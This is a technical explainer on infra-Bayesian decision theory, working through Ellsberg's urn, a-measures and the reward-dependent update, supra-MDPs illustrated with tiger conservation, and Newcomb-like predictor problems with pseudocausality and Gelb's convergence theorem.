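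Mahtani gives a good reply on behalf of imprecise probabilities. Suppose X is "you have just won the lottery". Anyone who saw the "X" side up would be almost sure that the coin had landed tails. The side that shows is therefore evidence about heads for everyone except someone whose probability for X is exactly 1/2. Ingrid has received evidence but can't tell whether it favours heads or tails. Her probability for heads *given* that "X" showed already ranged from 0 to 1 before the toss, so the imprecision was not new either.

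This is a convincing account of belief, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Ingrid can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks, the ticket is worth 0.1 more than its price. After she looks, the lower expectation of buying it is −0.4, so she refuses it whichever side is showing. She would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to look, whereas for an agent with precise probabilities, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. She loses the 0.1 only because she chooses again after updating, and would have kept it if she had committed before the toss to buying the ticket whatever the coin showed.

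## How infra-Bayesian agents update their beliefs

Ingrid lost her 0.1 on the painted coin because the decision she made after looking overturned the one she made before. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best in advance remains the one it judges best as events unfold. Agents with a single prior get this property from Bayes' rule, and Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. An agent that applies the maximin rule to a credal set and conditions each distribution in the set separately is not dynamically consistent. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a different update, which keeps some information about events that did not happen.

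### A plan that does not survive the news

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1 and the game ends. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 for a correct bet.

Let β be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3, so the probability of yellow is 2/3 − β. Evaluated in advance, the plan to bet on black wins with probability β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever the urn contains. The plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which may be as low as 1/3. The maximin rule therefore selects betting on black.

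Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution in its credal set:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3+\beta}$$

The probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Betting on red now guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/3, while betting on black guarantees only 0, so the agent switches to red. The agent could have foreseen this switch, which lowers the value of the game in advance from 2/3 to 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 in advance to have someone else place the bet on black for it.

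Choosing black was safe because yellow also paid, and the 60 balls that are not red are all either black or yellow, so fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. An agent that conditions stops counting the payoff from yellow. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the best maximin plan often hedges between branches, and an agent that forgets the other branches has no reason to keep the hedge.

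To keep to its best plan after hearing "not yellow", the agent needs an updated belief that depends on what yellow would have paid, as Hanany and Klibanoff show with a similar urn. Suppose yellow pays 0 instead of 1. In advance, red then guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0, so the best plan is red. Once the agent has heard "not yellow", however, the two games are identical, because the urn, the information and the remaining bets are the same. Any rule that uses only the remaining colours and their payoffs must therefore lead to the same choice in both games, which contradicts the plan in one of them.

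### A-measures and infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel store the missing information in an a-measure, short for "affine measure". It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. In the version that Aryal and colleagues programmed, neither λ nor b can be negative. If f gives the reward for each history, the value of f under the a-measure is

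$$a(f) = \lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives:

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{a \in \Psi} a(f)$$

The full theory also requires the set to be closed and convex and to meet some technical conditions. A credal set is the special case in which every member has λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the scale factor λ is how probable the agent's current branch was beforehand, and the constant b is the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out.

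Kosoy finds another definition more elegant. A probability distribution can be treated as a function that takes a bet and returns its expected value. This function is linear, so an even mixture of two bets is worth the average of their values. An infradistribution is also a function from bets to values, but it only has to be monotone, meaning that raising a bet's payoffs never lowers its value, and concave, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion describes concavity in terms of preferences, as when a coin toss between betting on black and betting on yellow beat either bet on Ellsberg's urn.

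### The update, step by step

Suppose the agent observes an event L. Let g be the reward that the agent's plan earns on each history, including histories that L has ruled out.

1. Restrict each μ to the histories that agree with L, without rescaling it. A distribution that gave L a low probability keeps a low total weight.
2. Calculate the expected reward on the histories that L has ruled out, and add it to b.
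3. Renormalise the whole set, so that a reward of 0 throughout the remaining branch is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1.

If L also stands for the function that is 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the rest, steps 1 and 2 together are

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

and step 3 replaces the lower expectation with

$$\underline{E}'[f] = \frac{\underline{E}[f] - \underline{E}[0]}{\underline{E}[1] - \underline{E}[0]}$$

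Step 3 subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides by the same number, so it never changes their order.

For the urn, we need to follow only the two extreme compositions, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. Steps 1 and 2 are linear, so every other composition stays between these two. The table shows the a-measures after step 2.

| Yellow pays | Urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant b | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
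|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays 1, the lower expectation is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as before the draw, so the agent bets on black, as planned. Renormalising changes nothing in this case, because a reward of 0 is already worth 0 and a reward of 1 is already worth 1. When yellow pays 0, the lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. The two games differ only in the constant for the urn without black balls, which is 2/3 when yellow pays 1 and 0 when yellow pays 0.

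If the agent would also have had a choice on the lost branch, the constant depends on what it would have done there. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel (as Diffractor) and Kosoy give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin landed on and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

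The coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so the observation doesn't favor either. After ordinary conditioning, the two answers look equally bad because each might get a reward of 0. But if the agent would have said "tails" had the coin landed tails, that branch contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts, saying "heads" has an expected reward of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" has 0.5 and 0.75. The agent should say "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5.

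### Is it a defect that the update depends on rewards?

Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different infradistributions because they have different goals. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that an agent's goals should not affect how it updates its beliefs on evidence.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends conditioning every distribution because a cautious agent should not reject one unless it is sure that it is not the true one. Her argument rests on an axiom. If an option is worth the same as a sure prize y once an event is known to have occurred, then a plan that pays what the option pays if the event occurs, and y otherwise, should be worth y in advance. If every distribution gives the event positive probability, an agent that satisfies this and her other axioms must condition them all on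 the event. The urn example satisfies the axiom, since a bet on red is worth 1/3 after "not yellow", and a bet on red that also pays 1/3 for yellow is worth 1/3 in advance. But the axiom covers only plans that pay y when the event fails, so it does not apply to the case where the agent abandoned its plan, in which a yellow ball paid 1.

Hanany and Klibanoff reply that anyone who wants both Ellsberg's preferences and dynamic consistency has to accept some dependence of this kind. Their own rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and the selection depends on the options available and the plan chosen. They also show that no single updated belief suits both versions of the game once a third option is added. In their urn, one colour has a known probability of 1/3 and a second has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Without the third option, an updated belief of 1/2 for each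 would leave the agent indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other, so it would never contradict a plan. The third option pays 19/36 whichever of the two colours comes up. It is not the best plan in either game, but to avoid switching to it, the agent must give the known colour a probability of at least 19/36 when the third colour pays 0, and at most 17/36 when it pays 1.

That is a strong argument that the dependence is unavoidable, but the dependence can have strange consequences. In the game where yellow pays 0, if the agent knows that it can take a sure 0.9 instead of betting after "not yellow", it will refuse the 0.9 and bet on red. Evaluated in advance, the plan to take the 0.9 guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.3, because there may be no black balls, in which case the chance of drawing a ball that is not yellow is one in three. Betting on red guarantees 1/3. After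 renormalisation, the bet on red is worth 1, as if the agent were certain that the ball is red, although red balls may make up only a third of those that are not yellow.

This is absurd as a belief about the ball, but the update only carries out the plan that the maximin rule recommended before the draw. The objection should therefore be to the maximin rule and the very wide credal set. An agent can also keep its beliefs separate from its goals, because neither its initial credal set nor its record of observations depends on rewards. Kosoy notes that an agent with plain credal sets could choose its whole policy at the start and follow it without updating. An updated infradistribution makes more sense as a summary of where the agent is in carrying out such a policy than as a belief about the world.

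*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* raises a different worry, based on a simulation of someone looking for a phone in a dark room, with two rival priors about where it is. When rewards on the ruled-out branches are high, the update greatly boosts the prior that predicted the evidence badly, so a little noise might overturn everything the searcher has learned. Such a boost has a milder effect in the urn example. The constant of 2/3 raises the value of every bet under "no black balls", so the minimum comes from another hypothesis and "no black balls" no longer affects the choice.

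### What Kosoy and Appel added

An equivalent rule already existed in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993), which studied how to update sets of priors and non-additive probabilities. As Pires describes their approach, the agent fixes an outcome h for the case in which the event does not occur. After the event, it prefers whichever option it preferred in advance when both options led to h if the event did not occur.

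Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured making h the best possible prize, so that the agent is always disappointed that the event occurred. The agent then keeps only the distributions that gave the event its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them. In the urn example, it keeps only the distribution with no yellow balls, so black has probability 2/3 and red 1/3. These probabilities are right when yellow pays 1, but when yellow pays 0 they would make the agent bet on black, against its plan. The agent sticks to its plan if h is what it would really have received had the event not occurred, and g plays this role in the infra-Bayesian update.

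In a second interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described the rule in terms of preference orderings over policies, without a-measures or concave functionals. She and Appel contributed that mathematical language, combined the rule with concepts from reinforcement learning, such as regret bounds, and applied it to problems in which the environment contains a predictor of the agent.

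### Averages and unions

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If it is willing to assign them probabilities, it forms a mixture, taking one a-measure from each hypothesis and averaging them with the prior weights $w_i$, for every possible selection. If it isn't willing, it forms a Knightian union, which simply puts all the a-measures into one set. The lower expectations are

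$$\underline{E}_{\text{mixture}}[f] = \sum_i w_i\, \underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[f], \qquad \underline{E}_{\text{union}}[f] = \min_i\, \underline{E}_{\Psi_i}[f]$$

Suppose one hypothesis says that the urn has no black balls and another that it has no yellow balls. If the agent mixes them with equal weights, black has a probability of 1/3, and the agent is indifferent between a simple bet on black and one on red. If it takes their union, the lowest probability of black is 0, so the agent prefers red. The agent can also nest the two operations. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment with the dangerous arm, it used a mixture over the arms inside a union of safe and risky worlds.

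A mixture of single distributions is again a single distribution, and for an infradistribution with only one a-measure the new update reduces to Bayes' rule. Start with (μ, 0), and let c be the expected reward on the branches that L rules out. After step 2, an option f is worth $E_\mu[fL] + c$. Renormalising gives

$$\frac{(E_\mu[fL] + c) - c}{(P_\mu(L) + c) - c} = \frac{E_\mu[fL]}{P_\mu(L)} = E_\mu[f \mid L]$$

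The constant cancels because it adds the same amount to every option. It can affect a decision only if members of the set have different constants, as in the urn. Aryal and colleagues used this to check their program. On four bandit problems, an infra-Bayesian agent with one a-measure and a Bayesian agent with the same prior had identical regret at every step.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

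Because each hypothesis is a set of distributions, it can specify one regularity and leave everything else open. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give this property probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no program can compute. Another hypothesis might cover only the odd bits, or only whether each bit matches the next. The agent puts a prior over such partial laws, and the true environment only has to lie inside one of the sets rather than match a complete description.

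Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead, for example by treating the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution, so the agent is a Bayesian again and has guarantees only if the odd bits behave that way. If it keeps the whole set, the agent is guaranteed at least the lower expectation, provided the set contains the true distribution. She added that wrong assumptions about the odd bits can prevent a Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even bits.

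This does not always happen. If all the hypotheses make the same predictions about the odd bits, their errors there affect them equally and cancel out. Suppose, however, that 60 percent of even bits are 0 and 80 percent of odd bits are 1. One hypothesis is right about the even bits and treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. The other treats the even bits as fair coin tosses and expects 70 percent of the odd ones to be 1. The second hypothesis predicts the whole sequence better, so a Bayesian with only these two hypotheses becomes almost certain of it and is then wrong about the even bits. A partial law about the even bits avoids this problem because it makes no prediction about the odd ones, but it also guarantees nothing to an agent whose reward depends on the odd bits.

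### Decision processes with sets of transitions

A partial law must specify how the world may respond to the agent's actions. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the world is in one of several states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* replaces these probabilities with credal sets. Its fourth part, *Crisp supra decision processes*, calls the result a supra-MDP and illustrates it with a population of Sumatran tigers.

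The tiger population is either surviving or extinct, and each year a conservation group either manages it with anti-poaching patrols or does nothing. With management, the chance of extinction that year is 0.06. Without it, the chance depends on how well the tigers' core areas are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time. The group's best estimate is 0.2 if connectivity is 25 percent and 0.08 if it is 50 percent, so the hypothesis allows any chance from 0.08 to 0.2, and the true chance may differ every year.

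The group can find its best policy by working backwards from the last year. With n years left, the value of state s is

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{\theta \in T(s,a)} \big( R(s,a) + E_{s' \sim \theta}[V_{n-1}(s')] \big)$$

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward and T(s,a) is the credal set for the next state. It is as if the group were playing a game against an opponent who sees each action and then picks the worst transition allowed.

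Suppose survival at the end is worth 1 and each year of management costs 0.1. With one year left, managing is worth 0.94 − 0.1 = 0.84 and doing nothing guarantees 0.80, so the group should manage. A group that knew the chance of extinction without management was 0.08 would do nothing, which would be worth 0.92. With two years left, managing is still better (0.69 versus 0.67). With three years left, doing nothing is slightly better (0.552 versus 0.548), because the tigers are less likely to survive until the end, which makes a year of protection worth less.

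Supra-MDPs can also simplify a model that is too large to use. A more detailed model of the tigers might have three states: surviving with good connectivity, surviving with poor connectivity, and extinct. Without management, the chance of extinction is 0.08 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. Merging the two surviving states gives one state whose credal set, without management, contains every transition distribution with a chance of extinction from 0.08 to 0.2. The true transition lies in that set however connectivity changes. A policy that guarantees 0.69 in the two-state model therefore guarantees at least 0.69 in the three-state model, as long as rewards do not depend on connectivity. However, the group gives up the chance to save money in years when connectivity is good.

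Working backwards is safe here because the opponent chooses afresh at every step, so outcomes on branches that did not occur don't affect the worst case on the current one. Ellsberg's urn is different because the same unknown number of black balls determines both the probability of yellow and the later probability of black. A supra-MDP could model the urn with one interval for yellow and a separate one for black given "not yellow". The opponent could then make yellow impossible at the first step and black impossible at the second, although no real urn allows both. Betting on black would guarantee 0 instead of 2/3. The agent would plan to bet on red from the start and never change its mind, but only because the model omits the link between the two probabilities that made betting on black safe.

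## Agents whose choices are predicted

The environments considered so far respond to what the agent does. An environment that contains a predictor also responds to what the agent would do, because the predictor can act on a forecast before the agent moves. The reward for an action then depends on the agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations it never meets. The environment's probabilities μ(o | h, a) therefore become ν(o | h, a, π).

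*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers compare careful and aggressive driving by letting the car pick one at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably comes out ahead because it causes fewer accidents. If the developers then make every car careful, other drivers learn this and start cutting in. Journeys take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety gain disappears. The test compared two actions under a mixed policy, but the developers needed to know how a policy of always driving carefully would perform.

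### Three problems with a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent chooses between taking an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") and taking both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the agent can no longer affect the contents and two-boxing brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, because a one-boxer can expect to find the million.

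XOR blackmail is named after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He writes a letter claiming that exactly one of two things is true, and sends it only if the claim is correct: either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since paying doesn't remove termites. Refusing is the better policy because an owner who would pay runs the same 1 percent risk of termites and also loses $1,000 in the other 99 percent of cases, for an expected cost of $10,990 instead of $10,000.

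In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying therefore gains $4,950 on average, while refusing gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing.

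| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Policy with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A causal decision theorist need not accept the last column as the standard, because someone who one-boxes and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But a designer who chooses an agent's policy before anyone predicts the agent's choice has good reason to use that standard, because the design then causes both the prediction and the action.

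### What ordinary learners converge to

Bell and colleagues studied what happens when standard reinforcement learners meet such problems repeatedly. Their learners are value-based: they estimate the reward that follows each action in each state, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes, but not what it will do on a particular round. It fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box holds 10 and the transparent box holds 5, so the expected rewards are

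$$E[\text{one-box}] = 10p, \qquad E[\text{two-box}] = 10p + 5, \qquad E[\text{whole policy}] = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But for a learner that one-boxes 90 percent of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so it starts to two-box more often. Both rewards then fall, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on is two-boxing every time, which earns 5.

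A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward *given that the agent follows that policy*. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner's policy converges, its value estimates become accurate, and in the limit it always picks an action with the highest estimate, then its final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting. If the learner stops exploring, the actions it still takes only have to be equally good. Always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem meets this weaker condition, so such a learner might end up with the best policy, but only because it stopped testing two-boxing.

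Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and goes there. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. The common ε-greedy learner takes its currently preferred action almost every time, so it cannot converge to an even mixture. Softmax learners, whose choice probabilities rise smoothly with the estimated rewards, can mix. In simulations of a lopsided version of the problem, they reliably found the best mixture if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never converge, although it has a strongly ratifiable policy.

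Kosoy, by contrast, has said that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner converges to one-boxing. The two claims concern different predictors. If the predictor foresees the actual choice on each round, the opaque box is empty whenever the learner tries two-boxing. Two-boxing then earns 5 and one-boxing earns 10, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, as Bell and colleagues point out. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard algorithms likewise learned the action with the highest expected reward in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model computes probabilities for the next word and then draws one at random. A predictor with the model's weights can foresee the probabilities, but it also needs the random seed to foresee every draw.

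Ordinary learners fail on the other two problems even when the predictor foresees every action. In XOR blackmail, a learner that has received the letter loses $1,000 each time it pays and $1,000,000 each time it refuses, so it learns to pay. In counterfactual mugging, it learns to refuse, because after heads it loses $100 each time it pays and nothing when it refuses. The $10,000 arrives in other rounds, after tails, so it never raises the learner's estimate of the value of paying. Bell and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions.

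### A state that includes the prediction

An infra-Bayesian agent already compares whole policies. Gelb's 2025 formalisation extends the decision processes of the tiger example so that the state records a predicted policy as well as the observations so far. The agent can't see the prediction and assigns no probabilities to it, so at the start every policy is a possible prediction. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

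- If the action is what the predicted policy would do in that situation, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation.
- If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the transition has no probability mass, and that course of events goes no further.

At the end of each round, the prediction becomes wholly uncertain again and a new round begins.

Because some transitions have no mass, the probabilities of all the outcomes may add up to less than 1. Gelb calls such an incomplete distribution a contribution, and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and, for each member, every contribution that is nowhere larger. If rewards r lie between 0 and 1, the value of a contribution θ is

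$$V(\theta) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,r(x) + \Big(1 - \sum_x \theta(x)\Big)$$

and the lower expectation is the smallest value in the set. Missing mass thus counts as the maximum reward, so a contribution works like an a-measure whose constant b equals the missing mass. Shrinking a contribution never lowers its value, so the smaller ones in the set don't affect the minimum.

If losing nothing in XOR blackmail is worth 1 and losing $1,000,000 is worth 0, then losing $1,000 leaves 0.999. Suppose the owner would pay. If the blackmailer predicts this correctly, the owner receives the letter and pays with probability 0.99, and has termites with probability 0.01, so the value is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.98901. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts a refusal, there is no letter and no loss with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the owner pays, which contradicts the prediction.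 That 0.01 is removed from the distribution and counted as reward, so the value is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. The lower expectation of paying is the smaller of the two values, 0.98901. An owner who would refuse gets 0.99 under either prediction, so the maximin rule recommends refusing.

The same calculation works for the other two problems. In the table, rewards for Newcomb's problem are fractions of $1,001,000, the most the boxes could hold. For counterfactual mugging, losing $100 is worth 0 and gaining $10,000 is worth 1, so breaking even is worth 0.0099.

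| Policy | Value if predicted correctly | Value if predicted wrongly | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one-box | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Newcomb: two-box | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Blackmail: pay | 0.98901 | 1 | 0.98901 |
| Blackmail: refuse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Mugging: refuse | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |

In these problems, a wrong prediction is never worse for the agent than a correct one, so the lower expectation of each policy equals what it would earn against a perfect predictor. The maximin rule therefore selects the best policy in all three. In the mugging, the agent still pays after seeing heads because the infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the tails branch.

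One-boxing can also pay when the predictor makes mistakes. Aryal and colleagues programmed a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque box when it is full. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is then

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1-p) = 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11)$$

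This rises with p if α is above 0.55, so the agent should always one-box. Below 0.55 it should always two-box, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. With Nozick's payoffs, the threshold would be 0.5005. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start. The experiment therefore checks that the program calculates correctly, but does not test whether such an agent could learn what kind of problem it faces.

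### The Nirvana device

Kosoy and Appel originally dealt with contradictions by adding an imaginary state called Nirvana, where an agent that contradicted the prediction received infinite reward. The maximin rule ranks choices only by their worst case, so any prediction that the agent had some chance of contradicting did not affect the ranking. In Newcomb's problem, this replaces both values of 1 in the "predicted wrongly" column with infinity, which leaves the answer the same.

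Missing mass makes the extra state unnecessary. It also avoids a problem with infinite reward when the agent has a prior over several hypotheses. If a hypothesis with a tiny prior weight offers any chance of infinite reward, that chance outweighs everything else the agent believes, whereas a chance of a reward of 1 counts only in proportion to its probability.

### Predictions that the agent never gets to contradict

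The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box *on seeing it full*. Under the best policies, the agent takes only the second box on seeing it full, and earns $1,000,000.

Suppose an agent would one-box on seeing a full box, but the predicted policy differs from its own only in two-boxing in that case. The second box is then empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does contradicts the prediction. No mass is lost, and the agent gets $1,000 if it two-boxes on seeing an empty box, or nothing if it one-boxes. The lower expectation of every policy is therefore at most $1,000. Under the maximin rule, the agent two-boxes on seeing an empty box and is indifferent about what to do with a full one.

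Transparency alone does not cause the failure. Suppose instead that the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent will take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If the predictor wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes when the second is empty, the agent finds the second box empty and takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction. The maximin rule therefore selects the best policy.

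Pseudocausality is the condition that separates the two cases. Let $\mathrm{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ be the set of histories that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor knows it. Let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories in which every action is one that π\* would take. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

$$\mathrm{supp}(\nu^{\pi}) \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is also optimal}$$

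No policy worse than π\* may differ from it only in situations that have probability zero under the worse policy. The first transparent problem breaks this rule. An agent that always two-boxes finds an empty box and takes both boxes. An agent that two-boxes on empty and one-boxes on full would do the same if it found an empty box, so the two policies differ only when the box is full, which the first agent never sees. Yet the first policy earns $1,000 and the second earns $1,000,000.

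Gelb's theorem concerns an agent that meets the same problem over and over. Let $R_\gamma$ be the average reward per round, with round k weighted in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and let $M_\nu$ be the infra-Bayesian model of the problem ν. If ν is pseudocausal, then

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \Big|\, \max_\pi \underline{E}_{M_\nu^\pi}[R_\gamma] - \max_\pi E_{\nu^\pi}[R_\gamma] \,\Big| = 0$$

As later rounds count almost as much as earlier ones, the highest reward a policy can guarantee in the model approaches the highest expected reward in the problem. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem.

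The proof concerns an agent that uses π\* in every round. If a wrong prediction would lower this agent's reward, pseudocausality ensures that the agent has some chance of contradicting it. At most a fraction c < 1 of the probability mass remains after one such round, and at most $c^m$ after m of them. Since missing mass counts as the maximum reward, a long run of wrong predictions stops being harmful, while a short run hardly affects the long-term average.

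The first transparent problem becomes pseudocausal if the predictor is slightly unreliable. Suppose that when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing a full box, it fills the box anyway with probability ε = 0.01. With rewards again measured as fractions of $1,001,000, a policy of two-boxing when the box is empty and one-boxing when it is full has a lower expectation of 0.011 in a single round, the same as always two-boxing. Its guaranteed average rises to 0.63 over 100 rounds and 0.96 over 1,000 rounds, while always two-boxing stays at 0.011. The number of rounds needed for a strong guarantee is proportional to 1/ε, so against a nearly perfect predictor the guarantee is weak unless the agent expects very many rounds. The Nirvana device would make one-boxing on a full box optimal even in a single round, because a 1 percent chance of infinite reward is enough to rule out the wrong prediction.

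### Does the model assume its own answer?

One critic objected that the Nirvana device only reproduces the modeller's assumptions. The modeller assigns infinite reward to wrong predictions so that they never determine the minimum, and could just as well have excluded them directly. The critic thought the failure in the transparent problem confirmed this, and said that the theory would contribute more if the infinite reward arose naturally.

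Appel had already shown how something close to it arises. An agent can work out the effect of an action by updating on the statement "I take this action", but the infra-Bayesian update requires assigning a reward to the histories that this statement rules out. Suppose one distribution in the agent's set gave the action a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. If ruled-out histories get a reward of 0, the first distribution has an expected reward of at most 0.2, so it tends to determine the minimum even though it predicted the action worse. If they get a reward of 1, the first has an expected reward of at least 0.8 and the second at least 0.2, so the better predictor tends to determine the minimum. This is a good independent reason to assign them a reward of 1, which gives contradictions the maximum reward.

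For this to work, the agent's beliefs must leave its own choice open. In an example that philosophers have used against evidential decision theory, turning left is worth 0.4 and turning right 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's choice and ruin its later decisions, giving a reward of 0. If the agent has a single distribution in which it turns left with probability 0.999 and turns right only because of a cosmic ray, an evidential reasoner turns left, since turning right would be a sign of a cosmic ray. With Appel's update, turning left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and turning right is worth 0.999, but only because it seemed so unlikely. If the agent instead has two distributions, one in which it intends to turn left and one in which it intends to turn right, each with a 0.001 chance of a flip, left is still worth 0.4006 but right is worth 0.5005. The agent then turns right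 because right is better. Complete uncertainty about the policy in Gelb's initial state also leaves the choice open.

Kosoy replied to the critic that the right test is to put a learner into a repeated problem, rather than a single round, and see whether it converges to the best possible reward. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how its world works and holds this knowledge in whatever form the theory requires. Ordinary reinforcement learners do not converge to the best possible reward in general, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably does if the problem is pseudocausal.

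This is a fairer test, because a learner has to find out which problem it faces before it can ignore any cases, but it does not fully answer the objection. The learner's hypotheses must include the right model, with its rule that contradictions have no mass, so the designer still supplies part of the structure. Kosoy also acknowledged that a learner could reach the best reward by trial and error over whole policies, without exploiting any regularity in the world. At the time of that exchange, she knew of no algorithm with a good regret bound for the full class of models, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

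### Updateless and functional decision theory

Two other theories recommend the best policy in all of these problems. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial beliefs and follows it whatever it then observes. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a function that the predictor also computes, and recommends the output that would have the best results. Both theories recommend one-boxing when the agent sees that the transparent box is full, a case where the infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent. Gelb describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage of being defined well enough to run as code in a learning agent.

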